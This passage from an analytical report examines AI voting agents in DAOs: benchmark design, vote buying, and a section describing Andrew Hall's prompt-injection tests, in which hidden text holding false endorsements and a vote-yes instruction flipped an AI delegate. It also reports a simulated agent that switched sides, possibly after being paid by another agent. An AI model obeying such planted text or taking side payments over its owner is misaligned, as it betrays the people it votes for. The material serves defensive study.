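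The numbers don't support that conclusion. Prices rose about half the time, roughly what would happen if the decisions made no difference. The agent's results are similar to the DAOs' largely because the two agreed on 92.5 percent of proposals. When they disagreed, the DAO's choice took effect, so nobody knows how the market would have reacted to the agent's.

When a DAO holds several votes at once, it is hard to attribute a price change to any single decision. Aave, for example, opened seven votes on March 11, 2025 and closed all of them on March 14, according to DefiLlama's list. A rise in the token's price that week would count in favor of all seven decisions, even if traders were reacting to something else.

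Lo Monaco and colleagues used a method better suited to finding causes. They estimated how the token's return on the day of the vote changes as support for a proposal crosses 50 percent, and found a jump of 4.7 percent. Proposals with 49 and 51 percent support are probably similar in other ways, and traders can't easily predict which will pass, so the jump is likely to come from passing itself. However, few proposals failed, and the result was less statistically significant when they fitted differently shaped curves.

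The same method could test an AI voter, though their study did not involve AI. If the agent has good economic judgment, the jump should be larger for proposals it supported than for those it opposed, although this would measure only what traders expected on one day.

### Why matching the winner is not enough

The agent's instructions are to choose the option that is best for the organization, but its main score depends on whether it chose the option that won the vote. For example, Compound's members approved proposal 62 without noticing its costly bug, so an agent that found the bug and voted no would have scored worse than one that missed it and voted yes.

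The proposal's author may also influence which option wins. Balietti and colleagues found that an option the author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 points higher than a similar option the author did not choose. Approving options had an advantage of 27.1 points, and options at the top of the list had an advantage of 7.7 points. In the largest financial DAOs, the author's advantage was smaller, at 27 to 33 points. These are associations, and authors may know in advance what will pass. They still suggest two more baselines for an AI voter, copying the author's vote and picking the first option. An AI voter could often copy the author early on, because authors cast the first vote in 54 percent of proposals with at least ten voters.

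The result of a disputed vote may be a poor measure of what the community wanted. The Block's *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing* reports on a plan to direct product revenue to Aave's treasury. Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, alleged that the proposal passed only because of votes from certain addresses. If he was right, an agent could match the result by siding with a few large voters against everyone else.

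A high score also doesn't mean that the agent represents a particular holder. If a holder opposes all new spending and the DAO approves 93 of 100 spending requests, an agent that matches every outcome votes against that holder's wishes 93 times. Xia and colleagues took the study to suggest that current models can approximate the median voter. That may be true of lopsided votes, but holders who disagree with the median voter are often those who most need a faithful delegate.

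### A smaller test that includes the rejections

*QOC DAO*, the plan for a DAO without human voters, includes a test that does report rejections. The test covers 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. Three OpenAI models scored each proposal against weighted criteria and voted based on the scores. The table also includes two programs that don't read the proposals.

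| Voter | Outcomes matched | Supported, of 70 approved | Opposed, of 32 rejected | Kappa | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 56 | 12 | 0.18 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 32 | 24 | 0.17 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 24 | 29 | 0.18 | 76 |
| Always yes | 68.6% | 70 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Always no | 31.4% | 0 | 32 | 0 | 70 |

None of the models matched as many outcomes as the program that always votes yes. GPT-5 was stricter than GPT-4-mini and agreed with the DAO much less often, but its kappa was about the same, so it was no better at predicting which proposals the DAO would approve.

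The last column weights a wrong approval ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection, and *QOC DAO* uses it to argue that GPT-5 may be the best choice when bad approvals are especially harmful. But a program that rejects everything would have scored even better. Both tests used past votes and treated the DAO's decision as the right answer, so neither shows whether the models or the voters judged the proposals better.

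### A better test

No study appears to have tested an AI voter on future votes while avoiding all these problems. To do so, researchers would fix the model and prompt in advance and give the agent only the proposal and the forum discussion from before voting opened. They would store those inputs and publish a hash of the agent's choice before anyone voted. Cybergov's published files could supply part of such a record. The researchers would report the agent's results separately for approvals, rejections and close votes, next to the scores of the simple programs.

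This test would take a long time because close votes are rare. Researchers would need about 195 close yes-or-no votes to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an agent that is right 60 percent of the time from a coin toss. At the rate of close votes in *DAO-AI*, they would have to follow about 5,600 proposals, more than Capponi and colleagues collected from eight DAOs over several years. They could shorten the wait by counting a vote as contested whenever the winner had less than 80 percent support, but that would make the test easier.

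For grants, researchers could also check whether the funded teams later delivered. Suppose a DAO funds 100 projects and 30 fail. If the agent had opposed 20 of the 100, and 12 of those failed, the failure rate would be 60 percent among the projects it opposed and 22.5 percent among those it supported. That would be evidence of good judgment, even though the agent disagreed with the DAO 20 times.

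Arbitrum would be a good place to start, because it expects grantees to report what they did with the money, as a commenter on akarazhev's *What DAOs actually fund* points out. Someone independent would have to check these reports, since grantees have a reason to describe their work favorably. The check would also miss good projects that the DAO turned down. If the agent supported one of those, researchers couldn't learn whether it would have delivered unless the team found money elsewhere.

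## Andrew Hall's test: changing an AI delegate's vote through the proposal text

The proposals in *DAO-AI* came from authors trying to persuade people. Once AI agents control many votes, authors will have a reason to write for the agents instead. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who studied delegation in DAOs, tried writing for an agent he built for himself and reversed its recommendation in about ten minutes. He used proposals to company shareholders, who also vote in proportion to what they own.

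### Two agents and two altered proposals

Hall describes both of his tests in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a post from his research lab, Free Systems. In the first, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a statement of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then deliberately chose a hard case, a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no on the grounds that the matter was ideologically contested and outside the company's purview. Hall would have voted the same way for the same reasons.

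He then hid a message in the proposal that people could not see but the model could read. The message contained false claims that large investors and the main advisers to shareholders supported the proposal, and an instruction to vote yes. The agent changed its vote to yes. Hall notes that recent models often spot hidden text and object to it, but are sometimes still fooled by it.

In the second test, Hall built his own version of Proxy IQ, JPMorgan's planned AI system for shareholder votes. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 the principles of ISS, one of the two firms that dominate shareholder voting advice. With the right prompt, the model matched ISS's recommendations on over 90 percent of 35 real proposals. But small changes to the instructions, such as emphasizing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed how often it agreed with ISS.

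Hall also looked for visible changes that a proposer might get away with. Various reframings swayed the model when it had no ISS principles, but having the principles made it much harder to sway. He still flipped its answer on one proposal, which asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. ISS had opposed the proposal, and so did the model until Hall added a section that presented the subject as a priority for investors and claimed that major asset managers supported it. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. It would also stand out in a DAO with a fixed template, but many DAO proposals have a looser format.

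### What such small tests can show

Free Systems publishes new research every week. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that AI companies change their products too fast to rely on slower research alone. The tests show that these attacks can work, since one success is enough to establish that, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

A single reversal could be partly due to chance, since models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. To estimate the text's effect, Hall would have had to run the original and altered proposals many times. If the agent had opposed the original in 19 of 20 runs and supported the altered one in 12 of 20, the change in text would clearly have affected its vote. The hidden message also combined an instruction with false endorsements, so the test can't separate their effects.

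The agent's original "no" is also weak evidence that it had learned Hall's views, because an agent that knew nothing about Hall might have recommended the same vote. The proposal was probably the one in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, which received 26.34 percent of the vote. Microsoft's board also opposed it, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025).

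The advisor's rate of agreement with ISS is uncertain too. If the advisor agreed on 32 of the 35 proposals, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 78 to 97 percent. Hall also seems to have adjusted the prompt using the same proposals on which he measured agreement, which tends to make the rate higher than it would be on new proposals.

Agents did less well in Hall's later class experiment, described in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Thirty students trained agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents then matched their students' votes on ten shareholder proposals 62 percent of the time. In a simulated legislature the following week, one agent changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, and she couldn't find out why. The agents could lobby and pay one another in the legislature, but nobody had tampered with the proposals.

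### The person who wants the money writes the text

Better models may resist Hall's tricks, but the weakness comes from how DAOs make decisions. A team that wants $500,000 writes the description that voters read and, on Snapshot, also drafts the options and sets their order, as Balietti and colleagues point out. An email assistant can safely refuse to let a stranger's message change its plans, but a voting agent has to let the proposal influence its vote because it is supposed to support good proposals.

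It is therefore hard to say where persuasion ends and an attack begins. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) count planted text as an attack, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one of their examples, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 although the order record authorizes $899.99. The buyer may describe the damage but has no authority over the amount.

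This definition works better when applied to individual facts than when taken literally. A literal reading would make every DAO proposal an attack, because its author is trying to influence a vote that is not hers to decide. A proposer has authority over what her team is asking for and plans to do, but not over the DAO's policy or what other delegates think. The text alone won't reveal whether she is lying about her own plans, so somebody has to check.

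| Technique | Example in a grant request | Can a human reader notice it? | Most useful defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Invisible text tells the agent to vote yes | Not by reading the page | Remove text that people can't see |
| False claim of support | The team invents endorsements from three large delegates | Yes, by asking the delegates | Verify endorsements or ignore them |
| Honest but persuasive framing | The team opens with last year's losses and mentions the price later | Yes | Compare the agent's answers to several wordings |

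Honest framing is a normal part of debate, and a filter that removed it would also remove the argument for the proposal. Framing becomes a problem when an author privately tests fifty versions on the agent and publishes the one that scores best. The DAO then sees a proposal fitted to the model's tendencies, even if every statement in it is true.

### How well newer models resist

Models have become much better at resisting instructions planted in what they read. The first row of the table comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Both tests came from the security firm Gray Swan but used different attacks, so the first row is not directly comparable with the rest.

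| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Hall's first test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks in chat succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, while attacks hidden in content that the model processed as an agent, as a voting agent processes a proposal, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time.

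Other models do much worse. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded on average, and 33.8 percent against GPT-4o mini, the model in the *DAO-AI* study. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), the rate was 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent for GPT-4o and above 83 percent for three small models with downloadable weights. DAO developers may choose such models because they are cheap, or because anyone can rerun them to check a vote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzed a public competition with 271,000 attempts on 13 models and concluded that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

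Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can divert an agent to a different task, such as sending out private data. An attacker in a DAO wants the agent to do its assigned task but reach the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 90 simulated cases on five models, including Sonnet 4. Without defenses, attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time on average. Software that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of planted goals from 15 to 2.4 percent. It cut the success rate of false claims about the current situation only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent, because those claims look like ordinary information.

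Their agents could also tell from the user's request which record or procedure would settle the question, such as the order record in the refund case. Voting agents lack this advantage because no record settles whether a grant is worth $500,000.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Neither holds for an agent like Cybergov, whose code and prompts are public. This openness lets token holders check its votes, but it also lets a proposer practice on a copy, so the success rates for many attempts are the more relevant ones. A DAO could reduce this problem by picking a model and prompt at random from an approved set after the proposal's text is final, and then publishing which ones it used.

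### Defenses for a DAO

The simplest defense is to give the agent only the text that a person would see. Software can remove invisible characters and hidden formatting before the model reads a proposal. It should also report what it removed, because a long hidden passage is good evidence of bad faith, though a few invisible characters can be legitimate in some languages. This would have stopped Hall's first attack but not his second, which used visible text.

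Developers can also mark the proposal as untrusted material and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this defense on an AI checker for DAO proposals. Planted instructions flipped the checker's verdict in up to 60 percent of cases without this defense and in 4 percent with it.

Their checker compares a proposal's description with what its code would do. It copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal, then simulates the vote and the execution to get a list of actions. A language model must find a passage in the description that justifies each action. For risky actions, such as payments, the passage has to name an address, an amount or a specific operation.

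On 144 proposals, GPT-4o caught 46.6 percent of mismatches when the researchers asked whether the code did anything hidden. It caught 83 percent when it had to justify each action, and all of them under the stricter rule for risky actions. In a test on 3,864 proposals, the full system caught 98.3 percent of mismatches, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. Attackers who knew the published method and rewrote their descriptions got past the system about 20 percent of the time.

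Cai and colleagues attribute losses of about $201 million to attacks in which a proposal's description and code didn't match. But in many bad grants, the two do match. If a team asks for $500,000 and never builds anything, the code still sends the payment that voters approved. Many offchain votes have no code to check.

Testing an agent on several wordings of a proposal can show whether its vote depends on the framing. Hall recommends tools that warn users when small changes in wording would flip a recommendation. A DAO could have its agent read ten neutral rewordings and count its vote only if at least eight answers agree. An agent that gives the same answer 95 percent of the time would pass this test on about 99 percent of proposals, while one so sensitive to wording that its answers are effectively coin tosses would pass on only 11 percent. At two cents per reading, the test costs 20 cents.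 When the agent fails, the DAO can have it abstain, as Cybergov does when its models disagree, or ask a person.

A false endorsement would remain in all ten rewordings, so one version should leave out every claim about who supports the proposal. If the agent's answer changes, its vote depended on those claims, and somebody can check them before the vote counts. Hall similarly concludes from his own delegate that prompts should direct an agent to what a proposal requires and away from who is said to back it.

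Large payments should still go to a human reviewer. Cai and colleagues intend their checker to sort proposals for people, not to accept or reject them. It flagged 671 of 10,190 executed proposals, so reviewers would have read about one in fifteen. A DAO that reviews only payments above a certain size should add up related requests, or a team could split $500,000 into ten requests of $50,000. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a payment. They need a simulation of what the payment would do as well, because rereading the description would only expose a second reader to the same text.

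### Are people harder to fool?

Human voters approved the malicious proposals that Cai and colleagues found. In Pepe Cash DAO, the proposal's description named a marketing wallet as the recipient, but its code sent 12.62 trillion tokens to an attacker's address. Voters in Aggregated Finance approved a transfer of 90 ether, Ethereum's currency, even though the proposal's entire description was the letter "a".

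People also respond to who supports a proposal. In votes where both the author and others took part, Balietti and colleagues found that the author's choice had an advantage of 45.6 percentage points, or 29.7 after they removed the author's own votes. Other voters may have deferred to someone better informed, or authors may pick options that are already popular. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS can shift 20 percent of the vote, so an invented one would probably sway many shareholders too. He did not test his altered proposals on people, so his results can't show whether his agents were easier to mislead than human voters.

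Agents have some weaknesses that human delegates don't. They can read text that is invisible to humans, and an attacker can test an attack on an exact copy of an agent. A human delegate may also remember that a team lied last year, which an agent that reads only the current proposal can't know. But if a DAO discovers a trick that fools its agent, it can correct the agent the same day and rerun its earlier votes to see which ones would change.

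## Vote buying: the Arbitrum vote market and what agents would change

LobbyFi openly sells votes in Arbitrum. Token holders delegate their ARB to the marketplace in return for income, and LobbyFi sells the combined votes one proposal at a time. In spring 2025 a buyer paid 5 ether (ETH), about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in a committee election. No AI agent is known to have taken part, but the sale shows that votes can already be bought cheaply, and agents would make them easier to trade.

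### Five ether for 19.3 million votes

The election ran from March 27 to April 3, 2025. Twelve candidates competed for three seats on a committee overseeing OpCo, a new entity that would carry out the DAO's strategy. In its forum post *OpCo*, LobbyFi estimated that a seat was worth about 66 ETH, counting a year's pay and a possible bonus of 100,000 ARB. A buyer could pay 5 ETH to have LobbyFi's whole bloc of votes support one candidate, or bid for the bloc in an auction that could close for as little as 0.5 ETH. If nobody bought the votes, LobbyFi would in effect abstain.

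CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a buyer using the name hitmonlee.eth paid the 5 ETH and supported Joseph Schiarizzi. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky". He came fourth, although the article implies that he won. The vote totals below come from the election record, Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, and the last column subtracts the purchased votes.

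| Candidate | Votes received (millions of ARB) | Without the purchased votes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 | 54.59 |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 | 50.21 |
| Frisson | 40.74 | 40.74 |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | 7.01 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | 12.30 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 | 7.41 |

If the whole bloc went to Schiarizzi, it lifted him from sixth place to fourth, which would have won him a seat if there had been four seats. Subtracting the bloc from his total can't show exactly what would have happened without the sale, because some delegates moved their votes to other candidates when they heard about it.

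The votes cost 52 cents per thousand. The tokens behind them were worth about $6.5 million, or 34 cents each, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15 percent of their market value. A candidate who valued the seat at 66 ETH would profit on average if the purchase raised his chance of winning by 8 percentage points.

CryptoSlate reports an even cheaper sale, of 20.1 million votes for 0.0652 ETH, less than $150. Colebrander and Nave found in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that LobbyFi's asking prices for its bloc in early 2025 ranged from about 0.5 ETH to nearly 19 ETH, always under 1 percent of the tokens' value. LobbyFi told them that it generally charges 1 percent of the expected gain when it can identify who benefits from a proposal. It charged almost 8 percent for the committee seat.

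### Why rented votes are cheap

Someone who rents votes to push through a harmful decision doesn't lose money when the token's price falls, as a buyer would, because the owners still hold the tokens and bear the loss.

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens worth $5 each. A team wants a $500,000 grant for a tool it will never build, and it needs two million more votes to get it. Paying the grant would lower the token price by 1 percent. Ten thousand holders have 200 tokens each, like the small holder who could expect to gain only a tenth of a cent by voting. The team offers them a cent per vote, or $2 each, and they all sell their votes.

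| | Receives | Loses or pays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team | $500,000 | $20,000 | +$480,000 |
| The 10,000 sellers together | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| Owners of the other 8 million tokens | $0 | $400,000 | −$400,000 |

The sellers would all have been better off if none had sold. But each would have accepted anything above a tenth of a cent, so in principle the team could have bought the two million votes for little more than $10. If the team had bought the tokens instead, it would have spent $10 million and borne $100,000 of the loss.

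This only partly explains LobbyFi's low prices. Colebrander and Nave found that 122 wallets had delegated to it, but one wallet supplied more than 92 percent of the ARB. The bloc was about 9 percent of all votes in the committee election, so that wallet's owner could not assume the votes would make no difference. A 0.15 percent fall in ARB's price would have offset the income from the sale. The owner may have thought that one committee seat couldn't move the price that much, or may not have looked at the election. LobbyFi's instant sales brought in only 5.2 ETH in the first quarter of 2025, which Colebrander and Nave equate to a yield of about 0.8 percent a year.

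Votes can cost far more when a buyer has millions at stake. In 2022 an attacker took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO, whose members voted to compensate the victims and then reversed the decision. Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, which had lost about $21 million between them, publicly offered Tribe's token holders roughly 10 cents per vote, more than $9 million in total, and a final vote approved full compensation. Colebrander and Nave discuss the case as possibly altruistic vote buying because the buyers argued that a DAO should keep its promises, but the buyers also stood to recover more than twice what they offered.

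Buying votes would not have been enough to raid Arbitrum's treasury. Colebrander and Nave cite an estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to overcome the likely opposition, and they counted only about 75 million available from vote sellers and lenders. Elections are easier to influence because a small difference in votes can decide the last seat. In one of their hypothetical elections for five seats, a bloc with 10 percent of the votes moves a candidate with 0.16 percent support from sixth place to fourth.

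### How Arbitrum responded

The DAO's Responsible Voting Policy allowed a candidate in this election to give himself no more than a third of his voting power. A delegate pointed out in *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread on vote buying, that LobbyFi's votes could not comply with the policy even if a candidate bought them openly, because LobbyFi did not let buyers split them.

The Arbitrum Foundation started that discussion after the election, and most of the delegates who replied opposed a ban. The DAO later dropped the policy altogether because, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*, vote-buying services had made it impossible to enforce. SEEDGov, the delegate organization that had questioned who controlled Event Horizon's agents, objected that "what can be enforced should be enforced", as another delegate quotes it in the same discussion. SEEDGov had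 a good point, because although an anonymous buyer could evade the policy, many candidates vote from wallets publicly known to be theirs.

In fall 2025 blockful, the company whose AI agents had voted in ENS DAO, bought LobbyFi's votes to run for Arbitrum's Security Council. Nine of the council's twelve signers must approve an emergency upgrade, so four can block one. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company called the purchase a stress test and said it would resign if it won. A commenter put the price at 1.4 ETH. Delegates who had held votes in reserve pushed blockful out of the top six, and it did not get a seat.

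Several delegates welcomed the test, but Entropy Advisors accused blockful of having "manufactured its own necessity" by creating the danger it wanted to be paid to study. A member who knew the council's procedures added that even if the winner resigned immediately, the council would be a signer short or have to change its signers onchain. Blockful replied that it had warned the Foundation months earlier and had failed to get a grant for the research. It estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million.

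In both elections, delegates learned of the purchase in time to vote against it, which they could not have done if the sale had been secret.

### Dark DAOs

In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018), Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described how a scheme they called a dark DAO could buy votes secretly and use code to hold both sides to the deal.

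Secret ballots normally discourage bribery because a seller can take the money and then vote as she likes. In a dark DAO, she would hand control of her vote to a program inside trusted hardware, the kind of sealed chip that Buterin would use to protect members' agents. The program would pay her and vote as the buyer ordered. The buyer wouldn't need to see the vote, and outsiders might not know the scheme existed.

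The four researchers wrote working code to demonstrate a simpler form of vote buying on CarbonVote, an Ethereum polling system. They argued that trusted hardware would allow vote buying that even the most advanced cryptographic voting systems seemed unable to prevent. Austgen and colleagues, at Cornell Tech and the research initiative IC3, later built working dark DAO prototypes on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that uses trusted hardware.

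Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a dark DAO in Arbitrum. Using a method from Austgen and colleagues, they grouped wallets by how similarly they had voted on 69 proposals. Among wallets that had voted more than ten times, no two had voted identically. When they required only 80 percent similarity, the largest group held 8.5 percent of the delegated tokens, and they attributed the similarity to shared opinions. This method could detect a bloc that always votes together, but it would probably miss wallets that sell one vote and otherwise vote as they please.

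### Agents that sell votes, buy them or take bribes

An agent could sell its owner's votes. At the price in the committee election, a holder with 200 ARB would earn 10 cents, too little to justify reading the offer. If an agent could read it for two cents, the sale would be worthwhile, so agents could put many unused votes up for sale and push prices even lower.

Agents could also bargain together. In the grant example, 10,000 agents that refused to sell for less than 5 cents a vote would collect $100,000, enough to cover their owners' losses. But the team could pay that and still gain $400,000 at the expense of everyone else.

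Experiments in other markets suggest that agents might either raise or lower the price of votes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models setting prices in a simulated market kept them above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that agents shopping on behalf of customers strongly favored the first proposal they received, even when later ones were better. An agent selling votes for a token owner would accept too low a price if it had the same habit.

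The closest real case is Hidden Hand, which doesn't involve a language model. It is a marketplace where projects pay token holders for votes on which trading pools receive newly issued tokens. For a 4 percent fee, holders can let it vote for them in whatever way earns the most. Colebrander and Nave report that it has handled more than $35 million in payments.

Agents would reduce a buyer's cost of finding sellers. Paying a person $20 an hour to spend 15 minutes negotiating with each of 10,000 small holders would cost $50,000, more than the votes themselves. An agent could do it for $200, at two cents per holder. LobbyFi's buyers didn't need this because one wallet supplied nearly all of its votes.

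There seems to be no record of an AI agent buying votes in a DAO, though a delegate has raised the possibility. During the dispute over Event Horizon's delegation, L2BEAT had no objection to the pool's users and their AI agents bidding together for the bloc of votes that LobbyFi planned to offer for 2.5 ETH.

A program has no use for money, so someone who wanted to turn an AI delegate against its own delegators could bribe its operator, who could move every vote the delegate holds by changing a few words in the prompt. Human delegates can sell out too, and blockful describes trading favors for votes in elections as "a known, ongoing practice", without giving examples. But a human delegate who suddenly changes position has to explain why, whereas a model produces a plausible rationale for whatever its prompt favors. Colebrander and Nave note that Event Horizon's system would technically have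 allowed it to sell its bloc of votes, but they do not report that it did.

A briber could also try to influence the model directly, as Hall did when he reversed his agents' recommendations with false endorsements. A payment from another agent might explain the switch in his students' simulated legislature, but the agent's owner couldn't find out whether it did. No public record shows anyone bribing an AI delegate in a real DAO.

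### Paying representatives to vote sincerely

Bribes are more tempting to representatives who aren't paid for their work. On the Cardano blockchain, holders can delegate their votes to representatives. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that these representatives received no direct pay as of July 2026, and warns that this may put off good candidates who can't afford to work for free.

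In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (October 2026), Beccuti and Schneider of the Cardano Foundation looked for a payment rule that would lead representatives to study a proposal and then vote for the side they think is right. In their model, a proposal is either good or bad, and an odd number of representatives vote on it. Each chooses an effort level x between 0 and 1/2, at a cost proportional to x. Her private judgment of the proposal is correct with probability 1/2 + x. Her share of the votes equals her share of the total effort, on the assumption that diligence attracts delegations. The representatives care about their pay and their effort, not the outcome.

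The simplest rule divides a fixed budget in proportion to voting power. A representative then earns the same however she votes, so she has no financial reason to vote either sincerely or insincerely.

The alternative pays only the winning side, and only if that side includes a majority of the representatives. A representative therefore wants to vote the way she expects the others to vote. If all of them put in the same effort and the others vote sincerely, they will most likely choose the side she thinks is right, so voting sincerely is strictly her best choice.

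The paper gives an example with three representatives, a budget of 1.2, a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and even odds that the proposal is good.

| | Pay by voting power | Pay only the winning majority |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each representative | 0.267 | 0.317 |
| Chance of the right decision | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Average pay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average pay minus cost of effort | 0.133 | 0.083 |

Representatives produce the extra accuracy by working harder for the same pay. The conditional rule also allows them to settle at the lower effort level, which they would all prefer. They could even all vote no on everything, because a lone dissenter would earn nothing.

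Beccuti and Schneider also prove two general limits. First, if people already expect the proposal to be good, or to be bad, no payment rule can make sincere voting strictly best for every combination of effort levels. Second, a fixed budget yields less accuracy as an equally hard-working committee grows. With 101 representatives and the same budget of 1.2, the chance of a right decision is at most 59.6 percent under their formula.

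The model leaves out bribes from outsiders, but its example can be used to work out how large a bribe would have to be. If pay depends only on voting power, even the smallest bribe is enough to change a representative's vote. Under the conditional rule with the higher effort, a representative who votes against her own judgment loses about 0.16 in expected pay, so a bribe has to exceed 40 percent of what she normally earns.

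That protection fails if the bribe becomes known. Once the other two learn that one of the three has sold a yes vote, each expects to earn more by voting yes too, whatever she thinks of the proposal, because a second yes guarantees a winning majority. The briber then has to pay for only one vote.

The conditional rule also depends on counting separate people. Beccuti and Schneider describe a committee of three in which one member holds 60 percent of the votes and splits into three identities. The committee then has five members, and this person controls a majority of both votes and members. An operator could do the same by running several AI delegates under different names, so Beccuti and Schneider recommend starting with a fixed committee and checking it for common control.

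### Should the market stay open?

Defenders of open vote markets argue that a price shows how much people want an outcome, and that a ban would only make the trade secret. A delegate wrote in *DAO Discussion* that others could respond to the purchase in the committee election only because LobbyFi's sales are public immediately. Another participant there wanted to encourage competing vote sellers and return the profits to the DAO.

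Colebrander and Nave add that an expert could use a vote market to prevent a mistake. In June 2023 Aave's voters rejected a warning from the risk consultancy Gauntlet about large loans to the founder of Curve, an exchange. He had pledged Curve's own token as collateral. Weeks later the token's price collapsed and Aave nearly suffered heavy losses. Somebody might have bought enough votes to make Aave follow Gauntlet's advice. But the founder could have bought votes too, and he had far more to lose if Aave followed the advice than any ordinary Aave holder had to gain.

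The main weakness of the argument from demand is that a price reflects only what one buyer stands to gain, while the losses fall on thousands of people who can't easily pool their money to outbid him. LobbyFi's price of 5 ETH did not reflect even that, because the company set it. The argument for openness is stronger. Public sales are better than secret ones as long as other delegates have enough spare votes to respond, and several people in the thread wanted more holders to delegate for that reason.

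Secret ballots are the usual remedy for vote buying, but they do little against LobbyFi, which casts the votes itself, or against a dark DAO, whose code enforces the deal. Beccuti and Schneider propose concealing ballots until voting closes and then publishing them so that delegators can judge their representatives. Concealing them stops voters from copying one another, but a briber could wait until the ballots are published and then pay.

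Locking tokens would make holders think about the longer term, since they couldn't sell before a bad decision lowered the price. Several Arbitrum delegates also wanted to pay holders for staking, or locking up, their ARB, which would compete with LobbyFi's low yield. But a holder who has locked her tokens can still rent out the votes, and the renter loses nothing if the price falls. One group of delegates expected holders to collect both the staking payments and the rent.

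Delays help against some purchases. If a DAO counts voting power before a vote opens, as Compound does, delegations gathered during the vote don't count. But LobbyFi already holds its delegations and sells only the choice of how to use them. A timelock after the vote can also fail, as Compound's did when nobody caught the bug in proposal 62.

Disclosure rules would have to identify the buyer, who may be anonymous. The delegate who noticed the problem with splitting votes asked who would trace the buyer's wallet and confirm that its owner had no link to a candidate. A buyer might also support the weakest candidate to damage the committee.

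AGV, Arbitrum's gaming fund, avoided these questions in its late-2025 council election. Under its proposed policy, if a candidate won a seat only because of purchased votes, the DAO would hold a second vote on whether to confirm them, no matter who had paid. The election notice, *AGV*, included a reminder of this policy. A rival could not use the rule against a candidate who would have won without the purchased votes. But the rule works only if people know about the purchase, and the published policy does not bar purchased votes from the second vote.

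## Proxy IQ and shared models: who controls many votes at once

Someone who controls the software behind many voting agents could change how they vote without paying any of the token holders, whereas a buyer on LobbyFi has to pay for votes. Corporate voting already has a version of this problem, because many large investors have long taken voting advice from the same two firms. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm dropped both firms for its US votes and turned to its own AI system, Proxy IQ.

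### JPMorgan replaces its outside advisers

Fund managers vote the shares they hold for clients, often at thousands of companies a year. Proxy advisers such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis study the ballots and recommend votes. These two are the predominant advisers in the United States, according to Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order on the industry put their combined market share above 90 percent. Board Agenda's *JPMorgan ditches proxy advisers in the US* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Rose accused investors of "robovoting", or following the advice without doing their own analysis.

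In 2026, directors whom ISS opposed received 12.6 percentage points less support than those it backed, according to *Staying Alive*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That gap probably overstates the firm's influence, since shareholders might have rejected some of the directors it opposed anyway.

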